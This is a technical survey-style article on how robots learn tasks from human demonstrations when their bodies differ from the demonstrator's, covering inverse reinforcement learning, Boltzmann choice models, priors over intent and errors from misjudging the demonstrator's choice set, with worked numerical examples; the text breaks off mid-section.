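# Learning from Human Demonstrations When the Robot's Capabilities Differ from the Demonstrator's

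## What changes when the robot's body differs from the demonstrator's?

In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, a robot learns a task from a recording of someone performing it, rather than from motions written out in code. The recording is a *demonstration*, and whoever performs the task is the *demonstrator*, usually a person but sometimes another robot. The approach is at least as old as ALVINN, a 1988 neural network that learned to steer a van from a human driver's example. It now supplies much of the training for vision-language-action models, large models that map camera images and an instruction to robot actions.

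A robot's *embodiment* is its body, including its shape, joints, hands or grippers, and sensors. A person demonstrating how to open a jar uses five fingers and a wrist, while the robot learning from them may have two steel jaws. The same robot may be able to turn its wrist through a full circle, which no person can do. A *capability mismatch* is a difference between the motions or outcomes that the demonstrator can produce and those that the robot can produce. Copying is a reasonable strategy when there is no mismatch, but when there is one, it may help the robot to start with assumptions about the demonstrator's *intent* (what the demonstrator was trying to achieve), what else the demonstrator could have done, and what its own body allows. Experiments are needed to test whether such assumptions reduce the number of demonstrations needed or help in situations that nobody demonstrated.

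### Three ways to learn from a demonstration

Most of the literature describes a task as a Markov decision process. The *state* describes the world at one moment, for instance the angles of an arm's joints and the position of a book. An *action* is a command to the motors. The *dynamics*, written P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. A *policy*, which the robot has to learn, picks an action in every state. A *reward function* scores states or behaviour by how well they serve the task. In reinforcement learning the robot receives these scores and searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest total, whereas in imitation learning it receives only demonstrations.

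*Behaviour cloning* treats learning from demonstrations as supervised learning. The demonstration supplies pairs of states and actions, and training adjusts the policy until its output in each recorded state is close to the demonstrated action, typically by minimising the squared difference. *Di-BM* (2026), a paper on multi-task robot policies, describes this as the most widely used approach in robot learning. It needs no practice on the robot. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reviews two well-known weaknesses. First, small errors carry the robot into states that no demonstration covered, where it makes more errors. Second, when demonstrators solved the task in several ways, a policy trained to minimise squared error outputs the average, so a robot that saw people pass an obstacle on the left and on the right may steer into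 the middle of it. A different body adds another problem, because the human's actions are muscle movements and the robot has no such commands.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) describes the usual procedure, in which the learner alternates between inferring a reward from the demonstrations and training a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. This takes computation and practice. It also requires a further assumption, because many reward functions fit any given behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits every behaviour, so the learner needs some way to choose among them. The advantage is that the reward describes the task and doesn't have to mention the demonstrator's joints. A reward for "book in the gap, nothing knocked over"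 applies to an arm of any shape, and the robot can search for a motion that suits its own arm.

*Imitation from observation* uses only the sequence of states in a demonstration, as in a video, and not the actions. In behavioural cloning from observation, one method in Torabi and colleagues' survey, the robot first tries out actions and records what each one does. It uses this record to fit an inverse dynamics model, a function that takes two successive states and returns the action leading from one to the other. The robot then uses the model to fill in the demonstration's missing actions and applies ordinary behavioural cloning. This method assumes that the robot has an action for every transition in the demonstration. If a human hand moves between two positions that no robot command connects, the model still returns an action, but that action cannot reproduce the movement. *Experience-Based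 Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) tackles this problem, which it argues earlier observation methods did not fully address.

### Which robot action is "the same"?

When a robot's body differs from the demonstrator's, someone has to decide which robot action counts as the same as the human one. This is the *correspondence problem*. The mapping looks obvious when the bodies are similar. *The Correspondence Problem* (Dautenhahn and Nehaniv, 2002) gives the example of two animals of the same species, where left arm corresponds to left arm and tail to tail. In *Imitation With ALICE* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2002), the imitator starts from a corresponding state and must find actions for its own body that lead through corresponding subgoals. These subgoals can be states, actions or effects, and the solution depends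 on which are chosen. In the paper's example, a robot learning to paint a wall can reproduce the painter's strokes one by one, or it can aim for an evenly covered wall by any means, including throwing a bucket of paint.

Researchers studied this problem in a toy world where chess pieces imitate one another. Suppose a queen moves one square north. A knight starting from the same square can reach the queen's new square, but only by making three moves that leave the queen's path. A bishop can't reach it at all, because bishops stay on one colour and that square is the other colour. Whether the knight has imitated the queen depends on whether we compare only the end points or every square along the way.

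*Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms* uses simulated arms with different numbers of joints and gives a formula for each kind of match. The state metric is the average distance between corresponding joints, computed as if both arms occupied the same workspace. If one arm has twice as many joints as the other, only every second joint of that arm counts. The action metric compares changes in joint angle in the same way. The effect metric ignores the joints and compares the lines that the tips of the arms paint, so an arm can score perfectly on effect and badly on state. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) makes a measure of similarity part of the problem's definition, because without one there is no way to say which action corresponds to which. The paper adds that inverse reinforcement learning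 resolves the problem implicitly but requires a lot of computation.

Later work with people and real robots has divided the problem further. *Hand2Robot* (2026), a system for learning from video that people record from their own viewpoint, separates three tasks: mapping human motions to robot motions, turning the video into robot training data, and accounting for differences in sensing. *ImMimic* (2025) measured the gap in motion that remains after *retargeting*, the conversion of recorded human motion into motion of the robot's joints or gripper. Averaged over four tasks, the gap was 0.065 and 0.066 for two simple grippers, and 0.075 and 0.078 for two multi-fingered hands. The more human-looking hands therefore did not, on average, move more like a human hand. In the pushing task, however, both hands came closer to human motion than either gripper, which suggests that the mismatch depends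 on both the robot's body and the task.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*. A robot arm has to put a book into the empty part of a shelf, but a stack of books is in the way. An arm with seven working joints can carry the book around the stack or over it, but an arm limited to three joints can only go over.

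If the seven-joint arm demonstrates and the three-joint arm learns, *the demonstrator can do more than the robot*. Recordings of routes over the stack of books are useful, but others show routes around it, and the three-joint arm may hit the books if it follows those as closely as its joints permit.

If the two arms switch roles, *the robot can do more than the demonstrator*. Every recording now shows a route over the stack, and the seven-joint arm can copy all of them. Nothing goes visibly wrong, but the robot may never find the shorter way around. Cao and colleagues leave this case to future work, noting that a demonstration the robot can copy can still be a poor one to follow.

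In the remaining case, *a control interface prevents a person from showing what they want*. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone using a joystick to teach an assistive arm to carry a cup of coffee. The arm can keep the cup upright, and so can a more practised operator, but this user has to coordinate many joints through one stick and at best manages not to turn the cup over. Moving the arm by hand, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching, keeps the demonstration within what the robot can do but lets the person control only a limited number of joints (Calinon, 2019).

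A real teacher and robot often combine these cases. A person can roll a pen between their fingers, which a two-jawed gripper cannot do, but the robot's arm may reach shelves that the person cannot.

### Two questions about feasibility

A behaviour is *feasible* for an agent if the agent's body and dynamics allow it. Cao and colleagues define a move from state s to state s′ as feasible when some action available to the agent produces it, and a trajectory (a sequence of states) as feasible when every move in it is feasible. The definition applies to both the demonstrator and the robot, which makes it easy to confuse two questions.

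The meaning of a demonstration depends partly on what else the demonstrator could have done. Suppose a seven-joint arm carries the book around the stack. If its operator could just as easily have gone over the stack, going around is evidence about intent, perhaps that the book has to stay low. If a lamp blocked the way over, the same motion is evidence only that the book belongs on the shelf. The *choice set* is the set of behaviours the demonstrator could have shown, and it does not depend on the learning robot's joints.

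The robot's capabilities affect how it should act once it has worked out what the demonstration means. The three-joint arm cannot go around, so if the operator had no preference between the routes, the arm should go over. If the book has to stay low, the arm should not go over either, and the right response may be to stop and ask for help.

According to Jonnavittula and Losey, existing inverse reinforcement learning methods often assume that the user could have chosen any trajectory consistent with the robot's dynamics, and so attribute to the joystick user abilities that only the robot has. This error can lead the robot to infer that the user wanted the coffee spilled.

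### The Boltzmann choice model

To get from a demonstration to an intent, the robot needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as standard. Write r for a candidate reward function, C for the choice set and ξ for a behaviour in it. The probability that the demonstrator shows ξ is

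P(ξ | r, C) = exp(β · r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over every behaviour ξ′ in C. Behaviours with more reward are exponentially more likely, and none has probability zero.

β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0, the choice is completely random and a demonstration carries no information about the reward. As β grows without limit, the demonstrator always picks the best behaviour in the set, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from the assumption that people settle for good enough. If we know only that a person's choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best reward, the Boltzmann distribution adds the least further assumption (it has maximum entropy), and a wider margin means a lower β. Only the product of β and r enters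 the formula, so a value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward.

The robot combines this probability with a *prior*, the probability it assigns to each possible intent before seeing any demonstration of the new task. By Bayes' rule, its belief in r after seeing ξ is proportional to P(ξ | r, C) times the prior probability of r.

In the bookshelf example, suppose the choice set contains two routes, over and around. Under the hypothesis "any route will do", both have reward 1. Under "keep the book low", the route around has reward 1 and the route over has reward 0. With β = 2, a demonstrator who does not care goes around with probability 0.50, and one who wants the book kept low does so with probability 0.88. If each hypothesis has a prior of 0.50, one demonstration of the route around raises belief in "keep the book low" to 0.64, and three raise it to about 0.85.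 With a prior of 0.80 for that hypothesis, one demonstration raises it to 0.88. If the choice set contains only the route around, both hypotheses give that route a probability of 1, so no number of demonstrations changes the belief.

The model comes in several versions. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to single actions and scores each by the reward expected if the agent behaves optimally from then on. The maximum-entropy approach (2008) applies the exponential to whole trajectories, as in the formula above. All versions are limited because, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* stresses, random noise does not cover every way people fall short of the best choice. The joystick user who tilts the cup on every attempt is not acting randomly, so removing the upright trajectories from the choice set describes the situation much better than lowering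 β does.

### Measuring the benefit

The basic way to measure efficiency is to plot the robot's success rate (the share of trials in which it completes the task) against the number of demonstrations. An assumption about intent or feasibility improves efficiency if the robot reaches the same success rate with fewer demonstrations than an otherwise identical robot without the assumption. Some studies also report the average total reward, which can reflect collisions and wasted steps that the success rate misses. Small numbers of trials make the comparison imprecise. For a policy with a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is about ten percentage points over 20 trials and about five over 100.

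Demonstrations also differ in how much time and effort they take to collect. A person can shelve a book by hand in seconds, but steering a robot through the same task requires equipment and takes longer. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, include time, data, computation, energy and human effort in efficiency. By that measure, a method that halves the number of robot demonstrations but needs long training in simulation may be no more efficient overall.

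Generalisation means success in scenes, with objects or on tasks that are absent from the robot's data. *Di-BM* cites earlier findings that more demonstrations of a single task alone improve results with new objects and in new environments, so a fair test of any added assumption keeps the number of demonstrations fixed. It also matters what is new, because a failure is hard to attribute when the body and the scene change at once. *The Imitator Game* (2026) distinguishes the mismatch between the two bodies from the mismatch between the demonstration scene and the scene where the robot has to act, and its benchmark varies the scene while keeping the difference in bodies roughly constant.

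Two systems may also reach the same success rate after very different amounts of engineering work. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that even when the goal stays "lift the cup", a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp and different contacts. Engineers then have to adjust the controller and make the new motion safe. Domae and colleagues propose that researchers report this work alongside the success rate.

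## Can a prior over what people want reduce the number of demonstrations?

A robot that starts with a high prior probability that people protect fragile things needs less evidence to conclude that a particular person is doing so, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the reduction.

Suppose someone carries a tray across a room. The short route requires 2 units of time and effort and passes close to a vase, while the long route requires 4 and stays clear of it. The person takes the long route. If they only want to cross the room, the long route has a reward of −4 and the short one −2. If they also want to keep away from the vase, passing near it carries a penalty of 4, which lowers the short route's reward to −6 and leaves the long route's at −4. With β = 1, the Boltzmann choice model gives the long route a probability of 0.12 if the person doesn't care about the vase and 0.88 if they do, about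 7.4 (e²) times as high.

Each demonstration of the long route therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "keep away from the vase" by 7.4. A belief of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the number of demonstrations needed to reach them depends on the prior.

| Prior for "keep away from the vase" | Demonstrations to reach 95% | Belief at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.985 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.982 |
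| 0.1 | 3 | 0.978 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.957 |
| 0 | never | 0 |

The required number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against the true intent. When the prior is small, making the true intent ten times less likely at the start adds little more than one demonstration. The increase is this small only because each demonstration here is so informative. With a less consistent demonstrator (β = 0.25), each one multiplies the odds by 1.65, and the counts for priors of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 rise to 6, 11 and 20. A good prior therefore saves the most demonstrations when each one carries little information. The calculation also treats demonstrations as independent choices, so it overcounts the evidence from a person who repeats the long route out of habit.

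No number of demonstrations can overcome a prior of zero, because zero times any number is still zero. A preference can have a prior of zero even if nobody explicitly assigned it one. If the robot's reward function has no term for distance to the vase, no setting of its parameters can express the wish to avoid the vase, and the robot has to explain every demonstration by something else.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

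Suppose the long route also passes a window, and the robot considers that the person may like the view. If "likes the view" and "avoids the vase" give the long route the same probability, only a prior or a different demonstration, such as one with the vase moved, can tell the robot which is more likely.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) studies how demonstrations narrow down the rewards that fit a demonstrator's policy. Some differences between these rewards are harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision. Other rewards lead to the same behavior in the demonstrated scene but to different behavior when the scene changes, such as when someone moves the furniture.

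Brown and Niekum write the reward of a state as a weighted sum of its features, R(s) = w · φ(s). In a grid, the features φ might record the colour of each cell. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the demonstrator's policy afterwards. If the demonstrator is optimal and chose a when b was available, then

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

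Each inequality rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. The weights that satisfy every inequality for a policy form its *behavioural equivalence class*. Any reward in this class that varies between states leads to a policy that is just as good by the demonstrator's own standard, so the robot doesn't have to find the demonstrator's exact reward.

Some demonstrations narrow the possible weights much more than others. Brown and Niekum describe a six-cell grid with one grey cell, where the agent has to reach the top left corner. One optimal path shows that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. A path from the top right corner, where the best policy detours around the grey cell, is enough by itself to determine the whole equivalence class.

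### The fewest demonstrations that specify a task

Brown and Niekum show that finding the smallest sufficient set of demonstrations is a case of *set cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the inequalities that bound the equivalence class, and each possible demonstration is a set containing the inequalities it establishes.

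The SCOT algorithm first computes the optimal policy and its inequalities, and removes any inequalities that follow from the rest. It then generates candidate demonstrations from each starting state and repeatedly picks the one that establishes the most remaining inequalities. This greedy procedure always finds a set of demonstrations that establishes every inequality, though not necessarily the smallest such set.

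An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes (2012) chose demonstrations to shrink the volume of the set of reward weights consistent with them. Brown and Niekum compared it with SCOT on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, counting a single state and action as one demonstration. Even at its most thorough setting, the earlier method stopped after 8.5 demonstrations on average, and a learner trained on them chose a wrong action in 19% of states. SCOT used 17.2 demonstrations, and the error fell to 0.7%. Volume is a poor guide because showing two equally good actions from the same state restricts the weights to a flat slice, which has zero volume but can still contain many different rewards.

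These counts apply to a learner that has no prior over the weights. A prior reduces the number of facts that demonstrations must establish. For example, if the robot already knows that people never prefer grey cells to white ones, no demonstration has to show this.

SCOT requires a teacher who knows the reward, so it can serve as a benchmark for learners but cannot replace them. It also lets the robot assume that the demonstrator is trying to teach. Brown and Niekum's BIO-IRL algorithm uses this assumption by favouring rewards under which the demonstrations look informative as well as optimal. For example, if someone teaching a reward for black cells would start at the far end of a corridor, a demonstration that starts elsewhere is evidence against that reward. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than standard Bayesian inverse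 reinforcement learning. However, SCOT had chosen those demonstrations, so they fitted the teaching assumption by construction.

Some evidence suggests that people teach this way too. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) describes a robot that samples rewards from its current belief and calculates how much its policy would lose under each. It stops asking for demonstrations once it is confident, usually at the 95% level, that the loss is below a threshold. In a 5×5 grid with four features, the bound on the loss fell close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Worst-case bounds from earlier theory would have required 1.6 million demonstrations to reach a threshold of 0.1 on similar grids. When 11 people taught two simulated tasks, the robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than with randomly chosen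 ones. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because people picked informative examples.

None of these experiments included a capability mismatch. Trinh and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot shares the demonstrator's features and can map demonstrated actions to its own. In Brown and Niekum's grids, the teacher and the learner have the same moves. We therefore can't infer from these results how large a teaching set has to be when the teacher and learner can reach different states.

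### Learning a prior from earlier demonstrations

In the vase example, somebody had to supply the prior. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn one from demonstrations of earlier tasks. Their method, MandRIL, looks for a starting point θ for the parameters of a reward network, chosen so that a few demonstrations of a new task are enough to adjust it. Training repeats four steps:

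1. Take an earlier task and split its demonstrations into two groups.
2. Start from θ and adjust the reward to fit the first group: θ′ = θ − α∇L₁(θ). L₁ is the negative log-probability of that group under the maximum-entropy model, and α is the step size.
3. Measure how well the adjusted reward θ′ explains the second group.
4. Change θ so that the adjustment in step 2 would have led to a better result in step 3.

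Step 2 compares how often the demonstrator visited each state with how often an agent following the current reward would visit it, and raises the reward where the demonstrator went more often. Step 4 takes the most computation because it differentiates through this whole planning calculation. For a new task, the robot repeats step 2 on the new demonstrations. Xu and colleagues saw improvement for up to 20 repetitions.

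For a simple enough model, taking a few gradient steps from θ amounts to finding the most probable parameters given the demonstrations and a bell-shaped prior centred on θ. Xu and colleagues call this a coarse approximation for deep networks. We can't read off the probability that θ gives to "keep away from the vase", so we can't check whether it is close to zero.

The first test, SpriteWorld, shows the agent an aerial image of three objects on varied terrain. The agent should reach one object, avoid the other two, and prefer some kinds of terrain to others. It learns from demonstrations in one layout and is then tested with the same objects rearranged. The score is the value lost compared with the best policy under the true reward. MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations. Learning a reward from scratch, the strongest alternative, matched it only with 20 or more. Two other meta-learning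 designs, which feed the demonstrations straight into a network, fitted the demonstrated layout but failed on the new one.

In the second test, the agent moved through simulated houses and saw them in first person. It had to walk to a target, or pick up an object and carry it to another room. The table gives the success rates with five demonstrations of each new task.

| Method | Carry, familiar houses | Walk, familiar houses | Carry, new houses | Walk, new houses |
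|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Reward from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary pre-training, then adjustment | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

The prior added eight to ten percentage points on the harder carrying tasks and at most three on walking, where there was little left to gain. (The paper's overall figures for MandRIL, 77.3% in familiar houses and 82.6% in new ones, are higher than these columns imply. The mix of tasks in the other rows would give about 72% and 80%.)

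The demonstrator and the learner had the same actions and dynamics in both tests. If they differed, this method could get the reward badly wrong. Suppose the demonstrator can climb over a sofa and the learner cannot. Step 2 compares the demonstrator's path with what an agent with the learner's capabilities would do, so it would attribute the difference to the reward and infer that the demonstrator likes being on the sofa.

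### Learning a prior from practice

Xu and colleagues' method needs many demonstrations of earlier tasks to reduce the number needed for the next one. BASIS, the method in *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022), avoids this by first training the agent with reinforcement learning on several tasks whose rewards the designers supply. This stage requires a simulator but no demonstrator.

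BASIS uses *successor features*, which separate what will happen from how much anyone wants it. The reward for a step is φ · w, where φ describes what happened in the step and w holds the weights for a particular task. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted sum of φ when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The value of an action is then ψ(s, a) · w.

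For instance, suppose φ counts red and orange fruit. Going left leads to 2 red fruit and no orange ones, and going right leads to 1 red and 2 orange. With weights of 0.8 for red and 0.2 for orange, left is worth 1.6 and right 1.2. With the weights swapped, left is worth 0.4 and right 1.8. The agent can re-evaluate both actions for a new person without relearning what each one leads to.

During practice, the agent learns one φ and one ψ for all tasks, and a separate w for each. When demonstrations of a new task arrive, it keeps φ and ψ and starts w at the average over the practice tasks. It then adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions probable under the Boltzmann model, while a second training objective keeps ψ consistent with φ. The method can be fast because, if the practice tasks covered the ingredients the new task needs, the agent mainly has to find a short list of weights.

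Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS on picking fruit in a grid and on two driving simulators, a highway and a roundabout. In the fruit task, the agent practised collecting one type of fruit at a time, and the demonstrator then showed a preference for 80% red and 20% orange. The baselines were IQ-Learn (an imitation method), inverse Q-learning, and a version of BASIS pre-trained on demonstrations instead of practice. BASIS exceeded the final performance of all three with at most about a third as many demonstrations. On the highway, it predicted the demonstrator's reward better than any baseline after a single demonstration.

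BASIS is efficient only in relative terms. In the fruit task, it still needed 10,000 demonstrations to reduce its shortfall to 15, when the expert's total reward was 40. Part of its advantage over the three baselines also comes from the design of the network, since a version with successor features but no practice matched or beat them on the fruit and highway tasks. The full method still did better than the version without practice, most clearly on the roundabout, where that version performed poorly.

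BASIS assumes that all tasks share the same dynamics, and the demonstrator shared them too. It is therefore unclear which parts of the prior would still work if the demonstrator and the robot had different bodies. The weights w describe preferences, so they might carry over from a person to a robot. However, ψ predicts what follows from an action, so a ψ learned with the robot's body would give wrong predictions for a demonstrator who moves differently.

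### Few-shot reward learning since then

*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) combines demonstrations of related tasks with practice on the new one. Its method, MPG, trains a network on demonstrations of many tasks to predict whether an expert would take a given action on the task just demonstrated. A second network estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest demonstrated one. The robot earns reward both for expert-like actions and for getting closer to demonstrated states, which helps it recover from mistakes that no demonstration covers.

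With 2 to 25 demonstrations per task, MPG succeeded in 81.2% of trials on average across nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. The best baseline overall, behaviour cloning with a demonstration as extra input, reached 40.7%. PEMIRL, a more recent form of meta-inverse reinforcement learning than MandRIL, reached only 11.0%. Liu and Zhang attribute this to the amount of practice meta-training needs when the total is fixed, so PEMIRL might do better with more practice. Without the related tasks, performance in most environments fell to about the level of the distance reward alone, so the earlier demonstrations do add something beyond that reward.

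The benefit shrinks with more demonstrations, as it did for MandRIL. Liu and Zhang no longer see a clear advantage at 200 demonstrations, where MPG averaged 85% on five tasks and three standard methods averaged 70%. Adding variety to the earlier tasks also stops helping fairly soon. For stacking blocks, results improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, but not from four to eight.

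MPG requires all its data to come from the same kind of agent, so its experiments cannot show what happens when bodies differ. It also learns the reward together with one policy, and Liu and Zhang report that this reward cannot be used to train another policy from scratch. This matters for robots with new bodies, because much of the appeal of learning a reward was that a different body could use it.

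### Priors from language models

The methods above all have to collect or simulate their own earlier tasks. Language models are trained on text that already describes a great many tasks, and researchers have begun to use these models as a source of priors over rewards.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to identify which parts of the scene matter. The robot hands over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. Given the instruction "stay away from the laptop", the language model marks the positions of the laptop and the gripper as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. Training then penalises the reward function whenever its output changes in response to an irrelevant number. A method that only receives the instruction as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach comparable performance.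 Performance here means how often the learned reward scored the better of two trajectories higher, which is easier than completing a handover.

The language model sometimes marks the wrong things, and the effect depends on how firmly the robot relies on its markings. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the numbers marked irrelevant, which worked well with perfect markings but badly with the language model's, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Deletion is the zero prior from the vase example, because once the laptop's position is gone from the input, no demonstration can bring it back. The penalty behaves more like a low prior, which evidence can overcome, though marking errors still reduced its benefit. On a real arm, the quality lost by choosing trajectories with the learned reward was 59% lower than the baseline's with perfect markings and 45% lower with the language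 model's.

A language model can also help a robot apply a learned reward to new objects. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses one to compare demonstrations with shortest paths through the same scenes and infer what the person seems to want, such as "pack art supplies". It then matches each new object to a training object that plays the same role, and the robot applies its old reward unchanged. For example, it matches modelling clay to a paintbrush, even though a dish scrubber looks more like a paintbrush and the word "toothbrush" is more similar to "paintbrush". Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, matching by role worked better than matching by appearance or wording.

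However, GIFT uses a single description of the intent instead of weighing several. Amin and colleagues point out that clay would be irrelevant under "set aside painting supplies". A demonstration with a paintbrush fits both descriptions, so if the language model picks the wrong one, the robot will pack the wrong things without signaling uncertainty.

In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), the language model writes the entire reward function as Python code. It receives examples of expert and random behaviour but no description of the task. It proposes programs, receives the states that each program scored badly, and revises the code over many rounds. An agent then trains on the best program, and its failures become new examples of what not to reward. On BabyAI, a family of maze tasks, the model worked from eight expert demonstrations per task. On standard simulated walking tasks,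 agents trained on GRACE's rewards roughly matched GAIL, an established imitation method, when GAIL had 200 demonstrations. GRACE scored 6,085 to GAIL's 5,521 with an ant-like robot, and 5,921 to GAIL's 6,521 with a humanoid. Each walking task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

The prior here is what the language model has learned about reasonable reward functions. That may include the reward functions for the test tasks, since reward code for popular benchmarks has been public for years. Sapora and colleagues added three maze levels of their own to guard against this, but the walking tasks are standard benchmarks.

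These studies don't include a capability mismatch either. Hwang and colleagues' demonstrators guided the robot's own arm by hand, and the walking experts in *GRACE* had the same simulated bodies as the learners. Amin and colleagues tested on new objects and layouts, but their demonstrations were robot trajectories. A phrase like "pack art supplies" doesn't mention fingers or joints, so it is a promising candidate for transfer from a person to a robot, but these experiments don't test that.

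### Priors on unfamiliar tasks

A prior learned from earlier tasks helps more the more the next task resembles them. Xu and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, but MandRIL kept its lead when they tested it with objects it had never seen and, as the table shows, in new houses. BASIS handled a mixture of preferences after being trained only on pure ones. Liu and Zhang's agent learned to open drawers and doors after seeing demonstrations of other tasks, such as closing them.

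These tasks recombine familiar elements. Every SpriteWorld task has a goal, two obstacles and a preference about terrain, whatever the objects look like. The experiments did not test MandRIL on a demonstrator who wanted to visit every object in turn, or BASIS on a driver who cared about something that none of its practice rewards had measured. Abdulhai and colleagues note as a limitation of their method that somebody has to design practice tasks relevant to what the demonstrator will want.

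Training on earlier tasks can also hurt performance on a new one. Xu and colleagues pre-trained a network in the ordinary way, to do as well as possible on all the earlier tasks at once, and then adjusted it to the new task. In the house experiment, this did worse than training from scratch in every column of the table, even though the network had been trained on the same earlier tasks as MandRIL. This is *negative transfer*, a loss of performance caused by adding data from another source. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, warns that meta-learned starting points can also be harmful when a task lies outside the training distribution. It suggests keeping several starting points and selecting the one that suits the task.

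In the vase example, a misleading prior only delays the right answer. A prior of 0.001 requires three more demonstrations than a prior of 0.5. The outcome is worse when the true intent isn't among the candidates. Suppose the person takes the long route because the floor near the vase is wet, but the robot considers only "cross the room" and "keep away from the vase". With a prior of 0.5, its belief in the vase explanation reaches 98% after two demonstrations and passes 99.99% after five. If someone then moves the vase to a dry corner, the robot will avoid the corner and carry the tray across the wet floor.

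More demonstrations of the same kind make this robot more certain without making it more correct. A stopping rule like that of Trinh and colleagues might not catch the error, because it estimates the possible loss from rewards the robot already considers plausible. The robot could then tell the person that it needs no more demonstrations.

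## What if the robot misjudges what the demonstrator could have done?

A robot can learn the wrong reward if it is mistaken about the choice set, the behaviors the demonstrator could have chosen from, even when its candidate intents include the right one and its prior over them is sensible. What a demonstration reveals about intent depends on the alternatives, so if the robot assumes the person had options they didn't have, the wrong reward can look right.

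### The coffee example in numbers

Jonnavittula and Losey suppose that their joystick user can't avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee, and that the robot must choose between two opposite rewards, one for keeping the coffee in the cup and one for spilling it. Let the first reward be the fraction kept and the second the fraction spilled, with equal priors and β = 5. The user wants to keep the coffee in the cup, does their best, and spills exactly 75%.

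Suppose the robot assumes that the user could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the user wanted to keep the coffee in, the demonstration has a reward of 0.25, and three of the alternatives are better. Its probability is

exp(1.25) / [exp(5) + exp(3.75) + exp(2.5) + exp(1.25) + exp(0)] = 3.5 / 207.6 ≈ 0.017.

If the user wanted to spill the coffee, the demonstration has a reward of 0.75 and only one alternative is better. The probability of the demonstration is then 42.5 / 207.6 ≈ 0.205. Bayes' rule gives "keep the coffee in" a probability of 0.017 / (0.017 + 0.205), or about 8%.

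Now suppose the robot assumes that only 75% and 100% were possible. A user who wanted to keep the coffee in would spill 75% with probability 0.78, and one who wanted to spill it would spill 75% with probability 0.22. The robot's belief in "keep the coffee in" is now 78%, although the demonstration, the priors and β are the same as before.

| Spills the robot thinks were possible | Belief in "keep the coffee in" after one demonstration | After three identical demonstrations |
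|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 8% | 0.06% |
| 0, 25, 50, 75% | 2% | 0.001% |
| 75, 100% | 78% | 98% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% |

More demonstrations make the robot in the first row more certain of the wrong answer, and lowering β doesn't correct the error. With all five spills in the set, its belief in the correct answer equals 1 / (1 + exp(β/2)), which is 38% at β = 1 and below one half for every positive β.

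### Too many alternatives or too few

A robot will rarely know the demonstrator's choice set exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate it. In their proofs, they assume that the demonstrator is perfectly rational (β → ∞) and always shows the best behaviour in their choice set. They also assume that the robot's set includes the demonstration. Finally, they assume that the reward is injective, meaning that no two trajectories have the same reward, so every set has exactly one best trajectory. Under any candidate reward, the demonstration then has probability 1 if it is the best trajectory in the robot's set and 0 if it isn't.

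If the robot overestimates the person, its assumed choice set contains everything the person could do and more. The extra trajectories may beat the demonstration under some rewards, so the demonstration's probability under those rewards falls from 1 to 0, and it rises under none. The robot therefore rules out at least as many rewards as it would if it knew the real choice set. With equal priors, this makes it at least as confident, and often too confident. It may also rule out the true reward, because its assumed set can contain a trajectory better than anything the person could do. If the demonstration is the best under some other candidate, the robot becomes certain of that one.

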